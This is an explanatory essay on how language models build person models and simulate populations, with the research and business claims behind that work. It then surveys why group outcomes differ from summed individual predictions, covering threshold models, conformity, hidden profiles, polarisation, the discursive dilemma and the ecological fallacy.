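# How language models model individual people and groups, and how to assess behaviour at the group level

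## What does it mean for a language model to model a person or a group?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft messages, take minutes and stand in for survey respondents. This work depends partly on what people think and how they will react, so a model that does it well must have some information about them. It may have good information about one person but very little about what several people will do together.

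Suppose a project lead, a designer, an accountant and an engineer meet to decide whether to launch a product in March. An AI assistant takes the minutes and will draft the decision. The engineer thinks March is too early. She told the assistant so the day before, while preparing her notes, but in the meeting she nods along with everyone else.

A *person model* is a system's representation of one particular person's beliefs, goals, preferences, and likely answers and actions. Here it would include the engineer's doubt. A model of a *population* represents many people as a distribution of answers or actions, with no interaction among them. It might estimate that 30% of engineers at such firms would call the date too early. To predict what the meeting will decide, the assistant needs a model of an *interacting group*, in which people see and respond to one another, so each person's behaviour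 depends on the others'. The engineer may speak up only if the accountant does so first. The decision is a *group-level outcome*, something true of the four as a whole.

Accurate predictions about individuals can still lead to a wrong prediction about the group, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each of the lead's three colleagues, asked alone, would object to March with probability 0.3. If they spoke in the meeting exactly as they would alone, and independently of one another, nobody would object in about 34% of such meetings (0.7³). If the lead instead opens by praising the date, and this cuts each colleague's chance of objecting aloud to 0.1, the figure rises to about 73% (0.9³), although no private opinion has changed. An assistant could also make the opposite mistake, forecasting the launch decision correctly while wrongly listing the engineer as a supporter.

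### How a language model represents people

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. It produces sentences by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The result is called a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The assistant can represent the engineer simply through how its probabilities change when her notes are added to the text, so it doesn't need a separate file on each person.

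A persona works the same way. Stanford HAI's *Computational agents exhibit believable humanlike behavior* describes Smallville, a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers gave each simulated character a short biography with a name, age, job, family, interests and a few habits, and a language model generated actions to match. The biography becomes part of the text that the model continues, so changing it can change the answer to the same question without changing the model's weights.

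Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their team made a model called Centaur by fine-tuning on more than ten million decisions from 160 behavioural experiments, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Unlike a persona, which describes somebody to the model, fine-tuning on human choices changes what the model predicts for everybody.

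*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. "The engineer thinks March is too early" describes a first-order belief. "The lead thinks the engineer is happy with March" describes a second-order belief, a belief about a belief. If the engineer knows that the lead thinks this, that is a third-order belief. People in meetings rely on these higher-order beliefs. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a review of systems that predict how their surroundings will change, reports that language models perform much worse beyond the second order. However, the study it cites is from 2023 and covers models several generations old.

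### Serving people and simulating them

A system can use what it represents about people to serve those who are present, as the assistant in the meeting does. It can also simulate people who are absent to forecast what they would say or do. For example, a firm might have a model answer as each of a thousand customers before a product launch. Simulated answers that replace a survey sample are called a *silicon sample*. A *digital twin* is a model set up with data about one real person to predict that person's answers.

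The serious errors differ between these uses. If the minutes record unanimous support, they attribute a false statement to the engineer, and it doesn't help her that the assistant reads most people correctly. If the minutes report her private doubt, the assistant has broken a confidence. But the assistant can easily correct a poor guess by discreetly asking her whether she wants her concern on record.

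A model can't check its guesses with the people it simulates, but a simulation can tolerate many errors about individuals, because a simulated customer who is too keen on the product can offset another who is not keen enough. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. *Homogenisation*, the tendency of simulated people to differ from one another less than real people do, doesn't cancel out either. It can leave the average intact while removing the minority who would have returned the product. And if the real people will influence one another, even a perfect distribution of their separate answers may give the wrong forecast.

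Training a model to be a good assistant also conflicts with training it to simulate people, because a realistic simulation of a tired customer sometimes gets a sum wrong when a good assistant would get it right. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large test of this by Binz and colleagues. They assembled Psych-201, a set of transcripts from behavioural experiments with about 208,000 participants and roughly 26 million responses, and measured how well models from three families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3) predicted participants' answers. Base models predicted better than the versions derived from them in nearly every comparison. Training for step-by-step reasoning worsened predictions the most, followed by training to follow instructions.

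The assistants also did worse than the base models on accuracy in tasks with fixed answer options, which suggests that the gap does not arise only because assistants answer more uniformly than people do. The gap has widened with newer generations of Qwen, even as the base models improved. These results cover only single participants in experiments, and the three model families leave out the closed commercial models that most people use. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that the best assistant is also the best at simulating people.

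### The claim and the people who make it

The case for building social models into AI systems comes down to a claim with three parts:

1. A capable system that serves people must model both individuals and groups.
2. It must turn what it picks up from words and body language into useful action.
3. Its makers and users must assess group behaviour in its own right, because tests on individuals do not cover it.

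Different people advance different parts of this, and most of them have something to gain from its being true.

Academic authors put it in terms of a "social world model". A world model, in robotics and AI, is a component that predicts how a situation will change, traditionally a physical one: push the cup and it slides. *Social World Models* (2025) extends the idea to situations that contain other active agents. At each time $t$ the system holds a social state $\mathcal{S}_t$. From it the system computes

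$$p(\mathcal{A}_t^{-i} \mid \mathcal{S}_t),$$

the probabilities of the actions of everyone other than agent $i$, the agent that is using the model. It then updates the state in the light of what everybody did. In the meeting, agent $i$ is the assistant, the state includes the engineer's hidden doubt, and the likely actions include her nod. Once she has nodded, the updated state should contain a lead who is surer than before that everyone agrees.

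*Agentic World Modeling* lists reasons such a state is hard to track. People cannot observe one another's mental states (opacity). Their beliefs about the social situation also affect that situation (reflexivity). For example, the lead's confidence in the consensus keeps the engineer quiet, and her silence then reinforces the lead's confidence. Shared norms, such as a custom of not contradicting the lead in front of others, also govern what happens next (normativity). *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025) treats an agent's interactions with a group as something to model alongside its interactions with another agent, and finds a "clear underinvestment" in social models compared with physical ones.

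The part about body language comes mainly from work on embodied AI, meaning robots, wearable devices and virtual characters. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) gives the example of Meta's smart glasses, which would have to judge a wearer's emotional leaning from tone of voice and facial expression to offer suitable information. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) includes relationships between individuals, groups and institutions among the things such a machine's world model should capture. Sang (2025), introducing the University of Michigan's behaviour-prediction model Be.FM, gives the simpler example of a self-driving car, which has to judge whether the pedestrian at the corner is about to cross.

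These arguments from need make it plausible that a robot in a family home would work better with a model of the family, but they leave open whether anyone can build one. Researchers who call their own subject neglected also have a professional interest in seeing it funded. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) goes further and proposes a training scheme that records each moment of a social scene as data: the state of the scene, what the agent observed, its estimate of others' mental states, what it did and said, and a score. The score depends partly on the satisfaction of the other parties, which are non-player characters like those in video games. Skill at pleasing them may not carry over to people. *Agentic World Modeling* calls social simulation premature because simulated agents drift out of their roles and forget their goals, and no language-model architecture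 yet includes a formal way to track commitments.

Investors have been less hesitant, and have funded humans&, a company that wants to build AI for collaboration among people. Its founders include former researchers at Anthropic and xAI, and Georges Harik, Google's seventh employee. It raised $480 million in its first funding round at a valuation of $4.48 billion, when it was three months old and had about 20 employees, according to a New York Times report relayed by Antena 3's *Un start-up de inteligență artificială, evaluat la miliarde de dolari*. An early project is an AI-powered messaging app. Eric Zelikman, the chief executive, told TechCrunch that the company's model will learn to ask meaningful questions, remember context over long periods and grasp people's motives and relationships, according to Liberal.gr's *Humans&*. Much like the assistant in the meeting of four, the intended product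 would help a team map its members' opinions, find where they converge and reach a decision.

Felicis, a venture capital firm that invested in humans&, says that current training rewards the most immediate right answer, while a group's success depends on long-run consequences that interact, so humans& plans to train its models on long-term results. The firm's announcement argues for its own investment and includes no measurement of how well any such model understands a group.

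In *The Simulation Company*, Simile, a company that grew out of the Smallville research at Stanford, announces a model that will predict "human behavior in any situation, at any scale". The company says customers already use its simulations to rehearse earnings calls, model the outcome of litigation and test policy changes. It raised $100 million in February 2026 in a round led by Index Ventures. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reports that it raised another $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion, in a round led by Greenoaks. Renbarger (2026), in *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human*, identifies several rivals, including Aaru, which reached a valuation of nearly $1 billion in December 2025.

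Dina notes that the figure of 85–99% accuracy is Simile's own claim and that others contest the premise. According to Observer, Simile's chief executive, Joon Sung Park, also says that it can predict about 80% of the questions analysts ask on an earnings call. Such percentages mean little unless readers know what they are measured against. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* explains that in the founders' earlier research, 85% meant that simulated people matched the real people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

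That result concerns people answering alone, and much of what Simile sells is of the same type. CVS Health, the American pharmacy chain, used 400,000 twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, and Gallup uses the platform for digital polling panels. But Turing Post traces the founders' research to a problem about interaction. A social network can test a button before launch, but it cannot easily test what thousands or millions of users will do to one another afterwards. Simile also speaks of simulating trillions of interacting decisions, but accurate survey answers are not evidence that it can do so.

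According to Latent Space, Park has also argued that models optimised to be rational can simulate irrational people badly, and that prompting may not be enough to fix this. He sells a competing product, but the Psych-201 results are consistent with his argument.

### Grounds for doubt

A sceptic could point out that AI already does a lot without any of this. Translating a contract or fixing a fault in a program takes some grasp of what the user wants, but the request usually supplies it and the user can check the result. Even the case for humans& includes the concession that AI systems keep getting better at answering questions, summarising documents and writing code while remaining tools for one user at a time. Unger and Narayanan, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, want AI that strengthens teams, but they describe this as a minority position in a field largely aimed at automating human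 work. The first part of the claim is therefore too broad. It is much more convincing for tasks whose success depends on how several people react, such as chairing a discussion or recording what a meeting agreed.

The other doubt is whether predicting people amounts to understanding them. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* reports a test of this on Centaur by researchers at Zhejiang University. In one version, they removed the task instructions and left only the text describing participants' responses. In a second, they reduced the text to abstract choice symbols, and in a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J whenever a certain symbol appeared. A model that relied on understanding the task should have fallen to chance in the first two cases and output J in the third. Instead, Centaur still predicted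 human choices better than specialised cognitive models on all four tasks examined when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when only the symbols were left. It did best with the original text, so the instructions contributed something, but much of its score evidently came from regularities in the answers.

Stafford's *Predicting human behaviour* describes a talk by Dokyun Lee, a critic of using language models as human surrogates. Lee argues that when a model recalls how people behaved in situations it has seen, or interpolates between them, this doesn't show that it can predict behaviour in situations outside that range, which are usually the ones people want forecasts for. Physicists can make such predictions because they have found the principles that generate the data. Lee doubts that language models have found equivalent principles for people, who adapt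 to circumstances and differ from one another. He also says that rewording a prompt can reverse a model's answer.

Stafford goes too far in concluding that the models will be useless to the extent that a situation is novel. Novelty comes in degrees, and researchers can test a model on experiments whose results appeared after its training ended. Centaur's developers claim that it succeeds on unfamiliar tasks. But Stafford is right to put the burden of proof on those who claim that a model can handle novel situations. The objection also applies to the meeting. An assistant may predict the engineer's silence using only a record of her past silences. If the lead then decides to collect written comments before anyone speaks, that record is a poor guide, and predicting what she will do requires some account of why she kept quiet.

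## Why does a group behave differently from its members?

The engineer may have kept quiet because she was waiting for someone else to object first. Suppose all three of the lead's colleagues privately think March is too early. The accountant will say so unprompted, the engineer will say so once one other person has, and the designer will once two others have. The accountant objects, then the engineer, then the designer, so the lead hears three objections. If the accountant also needs one other person to go first, nobody speaks, and the minutes record unanimous support for March, even though all three still think it is too early.

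An *additive prediction* forecasts a group's behaviour by combining forecasts of how each member would behave alone. Here it would add up three private opinions, predict three objections in both meetings, and be right about only one meeting. Social scientists have found several reasons why such predictions fail. Sometimes members influence one another, but a prediction can also fail when nobody changes anyone's mind, because of how the group combines its members' views.

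### Thresholds

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled how people behave when they wait for one another in this way. Each person has a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the person begins to see the benefits of joining as greater than the costs. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people join, but the model covers any choice between two options that depends on how many others choose each, such as whether to go on strike or whether to walk out of a boring lecture.

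Suppose each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once they see a certain number of rioters, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The riot ends with one person, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

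For the general case, let $F(x)$ be the share of the crowd with a threshold of at most $x$, and let $r(t)$ be the share rioting at step $t$. Then

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t)),$$

and the riot stops growing when it reaches a share $r$ for which $F(r) = r$.

If a researcher asked each of the 100 people whether they would riot alone, exactly one would say yes in either crowd. The additive forecast is therefore one rioter, which is correct for the second crowd but 99 too low for the first. Even a survey of everyone's thresholds could fail to distinguish the crowds if one person's threshold were off by one point. Inferring people's dispositions from the outcome is no more reliable. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

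He also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25, in case the result depended on the even spacing. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters stays at about six or fewer until the standard deviation reaches about 12.2, where the number jumps to nearly 100. Chance has similar effects. If a city's population has evenly spread thresholds and crowds of 100 gather at random, about half of the crowds will produce one rioter or none, because they have nobody with threshold 0 or nobody with threshold 1. Two cities with identical populations can therefore have very different histories of rioting.

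A group's behaviour also depends on who knows whom. Suppose a man will join a riot once half the crowd has joined, and 48 of the 100 people there are rioting. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, then the weighted share rioting is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins.

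Granovetter calculated these results for imaginary crowds and did not measure anyone's threshold. In his simulations, some crowds were more sensitive to small changes than others. When he added friendships to the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, the most common result fell from 100 rioters to one. The crowd with the missing threshold barely changed, and rarely exceeded five to ten rioters. So a small error about individuals can make the forecast for one group badly wrong and make no difference to another, and a forecaster can't tell from the average person's attitude which kind of group it is.

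### Saying what others say

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. Solomon Asch had already studied one reason why people have them, in experiments published in the 1950s. He showed a group of students a line and asked each of them to say aloud which of three other lines matched it. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant answered. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The real participants gave the wrong answer on about 37% of those 12 rounds, and about three-quarters of them did so at least once.

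A single actor who gave a wrong answer had almost no effect on the participant. Two had some effect, and three had nearly as much effect as a larger group. One ally who gave the right answer cut the errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell sharply when participants could write their answers down privately, so many of those who agreed with the group aloud probably still saw the lines correctly.

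Participants stuck to the right answer in nearly two-thirds of cases, so people overstate these results when they cite them, as they often do, as proof that individuals follow the crowd. And because the majority followed a script, Asch measured how one person responds to a fixed group, whereas in a real meeting the others would be responding too. Still, the experiments show that even a perfect test of what somebody perceives can poorly predict what she will say in front of others.

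Asch's participants faced a majority, although it was staged. A group can also do something that none of its members wants, as the management scholar Jerry Harvey described in 1974. On a hot afternoon in Coleman, Texas, his father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea, Harvey agreed for fear of being out of step with the others, and his mother-in-law said that of course she wanted to go. They drove there and back through heat and dust, in a car without air conditioning, and the meal was bad. Afterwards they discovered that all four would rather have stayed at home, and that the father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored.

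Harvey called this the *Abilene paradox*. Adding up the four people's preferences would predict that nobody goes to Abilene, but all four went. Each mistook the others' politeness for enthusiasm and then politely agreed, which misled the next person. The meeting about the March launch works the same way if the accountant and the designer share the engineer's doubt and each assumes that the others are happy. Harvey's story is an anecdote, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also suggests an easy remedy, because any of the four could have kept the group at home by saying that they didn't want to go.

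### Facts that never come up

A group can reach the wrong decision even when everyone honestly says what they think, because each person has only part of the evidence. Stasser and Titus (1985) give an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. The other six facts for A are divided among them, two each. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they shared everything they know, they would see seven facts for A against four for B and choose A. Psychologists now call this a *hidden profile*.

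Discussion doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a fact that three people know has more chances of coming up than a fact that only one knows. Suppose, for illustration, that each person mentions any given fact she knows with probability 0.4. A fact known to all three comes up with probability $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 0.78, compared with 0.4 for a fact known to one. On average, the group will then hear about 3.2 facts for A and 3.1 for B, so the conversation sounds evenly balanced although the full evidence clearly favours A. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, which makes matters worse because everyone prefers B at the start.

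In one experiment, students in groups of four read about three imaginary candidates for student president and then chose one together. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the other groups, each student saw only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. The four students together still had the complete profile, and the experimenters had warned them that others might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose A. In the groups whose reading favoured B, support for B rose during the discussion from 61% of members to 75%. After the discussion, students recalled more of the winner's good points than before, most of which they already knew when it began.

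The students had nothing at stake, and the experimenters had arranged the facts to mislead them, so the 18% is weak evidence of how often real committees go wrong. The mechanism is well supported. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in which groups that shared more of their members' unique information made better decisions (correlation 0.56).

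Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that almost half of all groups would still fail if their members shared every fact, because people judge new facts in light of the preference they arrived with. Groups also do worse when members hear each other's preferences. In face-to-face groups that Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt studied, 40% solved the task if they had to exchange facts before preferences, compared with 7% if they stated preferences first. A chair who opens a meeting by asking everyone what they favour may therefore make the decision worse.

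### Moving further in the same direction

*Group polarisation* is the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. The whole group moves the same way, although "polarisation" can also mean a split into two hostile camps. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups recommended riskier choices after discussion than their members had recommended separately. Later researchers found that groups that leaned towards caution became more cautious. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students' favourable view of President de Gaulle and unfavourable view of Americans both became more extreme after discussion.

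A small change to the example of A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose all three people know the same four facts for each option, and each also knows one fact for A that the others don't. Each person starts with five facts for A and four for B, and so slightly prefers A. If they share everything they know, each ends up with seven facts for A and four for B, and reasonably favours A more strongly than any of them did at the start. An average of their earlier views would also favour A, but too weakly. According to the persuasive arguments theory of Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, which Stasser and Titus discuss, most polarisation works like this, because the arguments that only some members know usually favour the side that is already popular.

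New information can't be the whole explanation. In the student-president experiment, support for A rose from 67% to 85% during discussion in the groups where everyone had read the same complete profiles. These students had no new facts to give one another, although they could remind one another of facts they had forgotten. After the discussion they recalled fewer of the winner's bad points than before. The main rival explanation is social comparison, in which people who find that others share their leaning move a little further in that direction to stay on the side the group admires. If the shift comes from arguments, a forecaster needs to know which members hold which ones, but if it comes from comparison, the forecaster may only need to know what members can see of one another's views.

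### Solving problems together

Groups can also do better than their members, and this too is easy to misread. Suppose a person working alone solves a puzzle with probability $p$, and a group of $n$ people solves it whenever at least one member can. If the members' abilities are independent, the group's probability of success is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each of $n = 4$ people independently solves a problem with probability $p = 0.3$, all four fail with probability $0.7^4 = 0.24$, so the group succeeds with probability 0.76. That is more than twice one member's chance, even though no one has helped anyone. Four people in separate rooms, called a *nominal group*, would do equally well if somebody collected their answers and picked out the right one.

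*Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) introduced this formula to re-examine an experiment by Marjorie Shaw that social scientists often cited as proof that cooperation improves thinking. Shaw had given three puzzles to 21 individuals and to five groups of four. Two of the puzzles involved getting travellers across a river in a small boat, with limits on who could be left together. The third was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves discs between positions without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

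| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Formula's prediction for groups | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 14% | 46% | 60% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 10% | 33% | 40% |

Lorge and Solomon could reject the formula only for the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, which three of the five groups solved and no individual did. On the other two puzzles, the groups beat the formula's prediction by a margin small enough to be chance. But a statistical test on five groups can detect only large differences, and the groups did better than predicted on all three puzzles.

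One explanation is that the puzzles have stages. If one person can find only the first step and another only the second, together they may finish a puzzle that neither could solve alone. A two-stage version of the formula closely reproduces Shaw's results, but Lorge and Solomon chose some of its numbers for that purpose, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible. The simple formula has lasted mainly as a baseline. Hoppe used it this way in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, where a group has to do better than the formula predicts before its success can be credited to interaction among its members.

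Real groups often fall short of such baselines. Ivan Steiner's 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity* explains why: a group's actual productivity is its potential productivity minus its losses from faulty process. Steiner divided these *process losses* into losses of motivation, as when people make less effort because others will cover for them, and losses of coordination, as when the group fails to use the abilities it has. Lorge and Solomon had noticed one coordination loss, in which a majority who can't solve the problem stop a minority who can, but they set it aside because they did not expect it in Shaw's groups.

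In the earlier example, four people each succeed with probability 0.3, and the group succeeds with probability 0.76 if one solver is always enough. If a lone solver convinces the other three only half the time, while two or more solvers always prevail, the group's probability of success falls to 0.55. If the group adopts an answer only when at least three members have found it independently, the probability falls to 0.08, well below that of one person alone, although the members are equally able in all three cases.

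Whether a group has gained or lost from working together therefore depends on what its performance is compared with. A group that succeeds 55% of the time does better than its average member but worse than it would if its best member prevailed. In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt draw a similar distinction for hidden profiles. They average the quality of members' decisions before discussion to measure what the group would achieve without any group process. They treat what it would achieve without any harmful process as a separate question.

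### Majorities that contradict one another

A group can behave differently from its members even when nobody persuades, shames or misinforms anyone. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, he owes them if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it. Each judge reasons correctly from their own beliefs.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Does he owe damages? |
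|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court of three judges rules by two votes to one that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he owes nothing. These rulings are inconsistent, even though each judge's own views are consistent. The defendant loses if the court votes only on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from them, but he wins if it votes directly on whether he owes anything.

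The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts. The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that it affects any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and called it the *discursive dilemma*. It need not be rare. If each judge accepts each premise independently with probability one half, there are 64 equally likely combinations of opinions, and six of them (about 9%) produce the contradiction.

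Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when propositions are connected in this way, no procedure for combining members' opinions can meet all of a short list of natural demands. The procedure should work for any set of consistent individual opinions, treat all members alike, apply the same rule to every proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. Since a group has to give up at least one of these, many give up applying the same rule to every proposition, for instance by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows from them.

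So even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the three judges can't predict the verdict without also knowing the order of business.

### From the group back to its members

It is just as easy to make errors when inferring from groups to individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist Robinson examined how social scientists who lacked data on individuals commonly correlated percentages for districts or states and drew conclusions about people. Robinson could check this practice against the 1930 United States census, which had data for both individuals and areas. A correlation of 1 means that two things go together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises.

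| Correlation with illiteracy | Across persons | Across 48 states | Across nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The figures for areas greatly exaggerate the relation among individuals in the first row and reverse it in the second. In Robinson's counts, about 10% of foreign-born residents aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the country, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy.

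Two invented regions of 100 people each show how both can be true. The north has 30 immigrants, three of them illiterate, and 70 natives, one of them illiterate. The south has 10 immigrants, two of them illiterate, and 90 natives, nine of them illiterate. Immigrants are more often illiterate than natives in both regions. But the north, which has three times as many immigrants, has a lower illiteracy rate than the south, 4% against 11%. This would happen if immigrants settled mainly where schools were better.

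Robinson traced the error to what percentages leave out. If half of a town's people are immigrants and half are illiterate, these could be the same people, entirely different people or anything in between. His equation, rearranged, is

$$r = \eta_X\eta_Y\,r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_e$ the correlation across areas and $r_w$ the average correlation among individuals within an area. The two $\eta$ terms measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by area, from 0 to 1. If both are 0.3, the correlation across areas is multiplied by 0.09, so even a correlation of 0.9 adds only about 0.08 to $r$. The rest of $r$ comes from the within-area correlation, which the percentages do not measure.

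Later writers named this mistake the *ecological fallacy*. It can occur even with few people. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a 2025 critique of an epidemiological study, illustrates it with 16 invented individuals in four groups, where the group averages correlate at 0.998 but the individual values correlate at −0.072.

Robinson's paper made many researchers distrust all group data, which was an overreaction. According to Harvard Medical School, a team at the Harvard School of Public Health has since reanalysed his census data and does not dispute his calculations, but it rejects the lesson that only individual data matter. Illiteracy also varied with the state people lived in, and the laws that segregated Southern schools had especially strong effects on Black residents. Individual records that left out the state would hide its effect. Robinson's warning applies only to using state percentages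 as evidence about individuals, and they remain good evidence about states.

### The individualist's objection

Methodological individualists hold that any explanation of a social event must come down to individuals' beliefs, desires, actions and effects on one another. They consider it imprecise to say that a group behaves differently from its members, because groups have no minds, so the members and their interactions must determine what the group does. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* presents a moderate version of this view, in which causes ultimately operate on individuals, but a group's characteristics can affect what happens to its members.

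The individualist is right that the outcome in Granovetter's crowds can be calculated from facts about people, whom Granovetter even assumes to be rational. It is enough to know all 100 thresholds and that everyone can see everyone else. Additive prediction still fails because it uses less information. Let $a_i(s)$ be what person $i$ does when the others are doing $s$. The individualist says that the outcome depends on these functions for all the members, together with who can observe whom and in what order they act. An additive prediction uses only $a_i(0)$, what each person would do if nobody else were acting. In both crowds, one person would riot and 99 would not, so the additive prediction is the same for both. The crowds differ in how one person would respond to a single rioter, which nobody can observe by watching that person alone. Granovetter concludes that knowing people's preferences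 is usually necessary for explaining what a crowd does, but never sufficient without a model of how the preferences combine.

The individualist can rightly answer that researchers should ask better questions, such as what the engineer would say if the accountant had already objected. Researchers who do this are modelling an interacting group and no longer making additive predictions. The number of possible questions also grows quickly. Each person could face eight combinations of the others speaking or staying silent in a meeting of four, and 524,288 in a meeting of 20. A threshold reduces all of these to one number by assuming that only the count of speakers matters. That assumption easily fails, as it does for the man with 15 friends in the riot.

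The three judges are a harder case for the individualist, because even a full account of their beliefs doesn't determine the verdict without the voting rule. Perhaps the individualist can save the philosophical position by describing the rule as something that individuals follow. In practice, though, we still have to find out what the rule is, and we can't do that by interviewing the judges about the defendant.

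### When adding up works

Predicting a group's behaviour by adding up predictions for its members works best when people act without seeing what the others do and a known rule combines the results. If a town votes by secret ballot on a single question, and asking people how they will vote doesn't change their minds, counting their intentions is the right method. The same goes for quantities that are sums by definition, such as how much water a street uses in a day, as long as neighbours don't influence one another's use.

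The formula for puzzles can also give a fair forecast for groups that talk, if everyone recognises a correct answer as soon as one person gives it. That is more likely for a puzzle about a boat than for a choice between candidates, where no test can show who was right.

For choices of that kind, counting the members' initial preferences can predict the group's decision well. In 47 of the groups that Stasser and Titus studied, one candidate had more supporters than any other before the discussion began, and 43 of these groups went on to choose that candidate. This method would have predicted most decisions correctly, including most of the bad ones, while a forecaster who expected the members to combine and use all their knowledge would usually have been wrong.

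Which groups do well also depends on how knowledge is distributed among their members. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the culprit in a criminal case. When everyone had the same evidence, groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed, but when each member held clues that the others lacked, groups that included people who knew one another did best. The researchers attributed this to the strangers mostly aggregating their individual views while the familiar groups pooled their information. So adding up members' views describes some groups better than others, even on the same task.

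When people influence one another, the forecast can still be right if the group is far from a tipping point. A crowd in which no one is willing to be the second rioter will stay quiet, even if the forecaster is quite wrong about everybody else. If only the average over many groups matters, the effects of who happened to speak first may also cancel out, but a shift that affects every group in the same direction, such as polarisation, will not.

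A group can make itself easier to predict. If the project lead collects written comments before anyone speaks, each comment should be close to what its writer would say alone, and the engineer's doubt will probably be among them. What the four decide after reading the comments will still depend on how they respond to one another.

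## How well can a model predict a particular person?

Any forecast of the meeting needs a person model of each member, whether the forecast adds up the members or models their effects on one another. Researchers usually test person models in the easiest setting, where someone answers questions alone and the model has to give the same answers.

### Building a person model

The cheapest method is to add a demographic profile to the prompt, the text that the model continues. The profile gives a few facts about the engineer, such as her age, education, income and politics. A longer prompt can include her answers to past surveys. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) proposes using existing socio-economic surveys, on matters such as work, family and use of time, so that nobody has to collect new data. The prompt can also contain the transcript of a long interview in which she helped choose the topics.

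A developer can combine any of these with fine-tuning on human answers, usually from many people. The prompt then specifies whose answers the fine-tuned model should predict.

During a conversation, an assistant can also infer what someone is like and save notes, which the program adds to the prompt the next time they talk. The assistant in the meeting got its information about the engineer's doubt this way.

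*Synthetic Personalities* calls every digital twin a "lossy representation" because no set of inputs captures a whole person. How much is lost depends on the method and on what the model has to predict.

### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of interviews, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the country in age, sex, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project and adding its own follow-up questions. It asked people for their life stories and their views on issues such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

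The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took a personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they did all of this again. To predict a participant's answers, the researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

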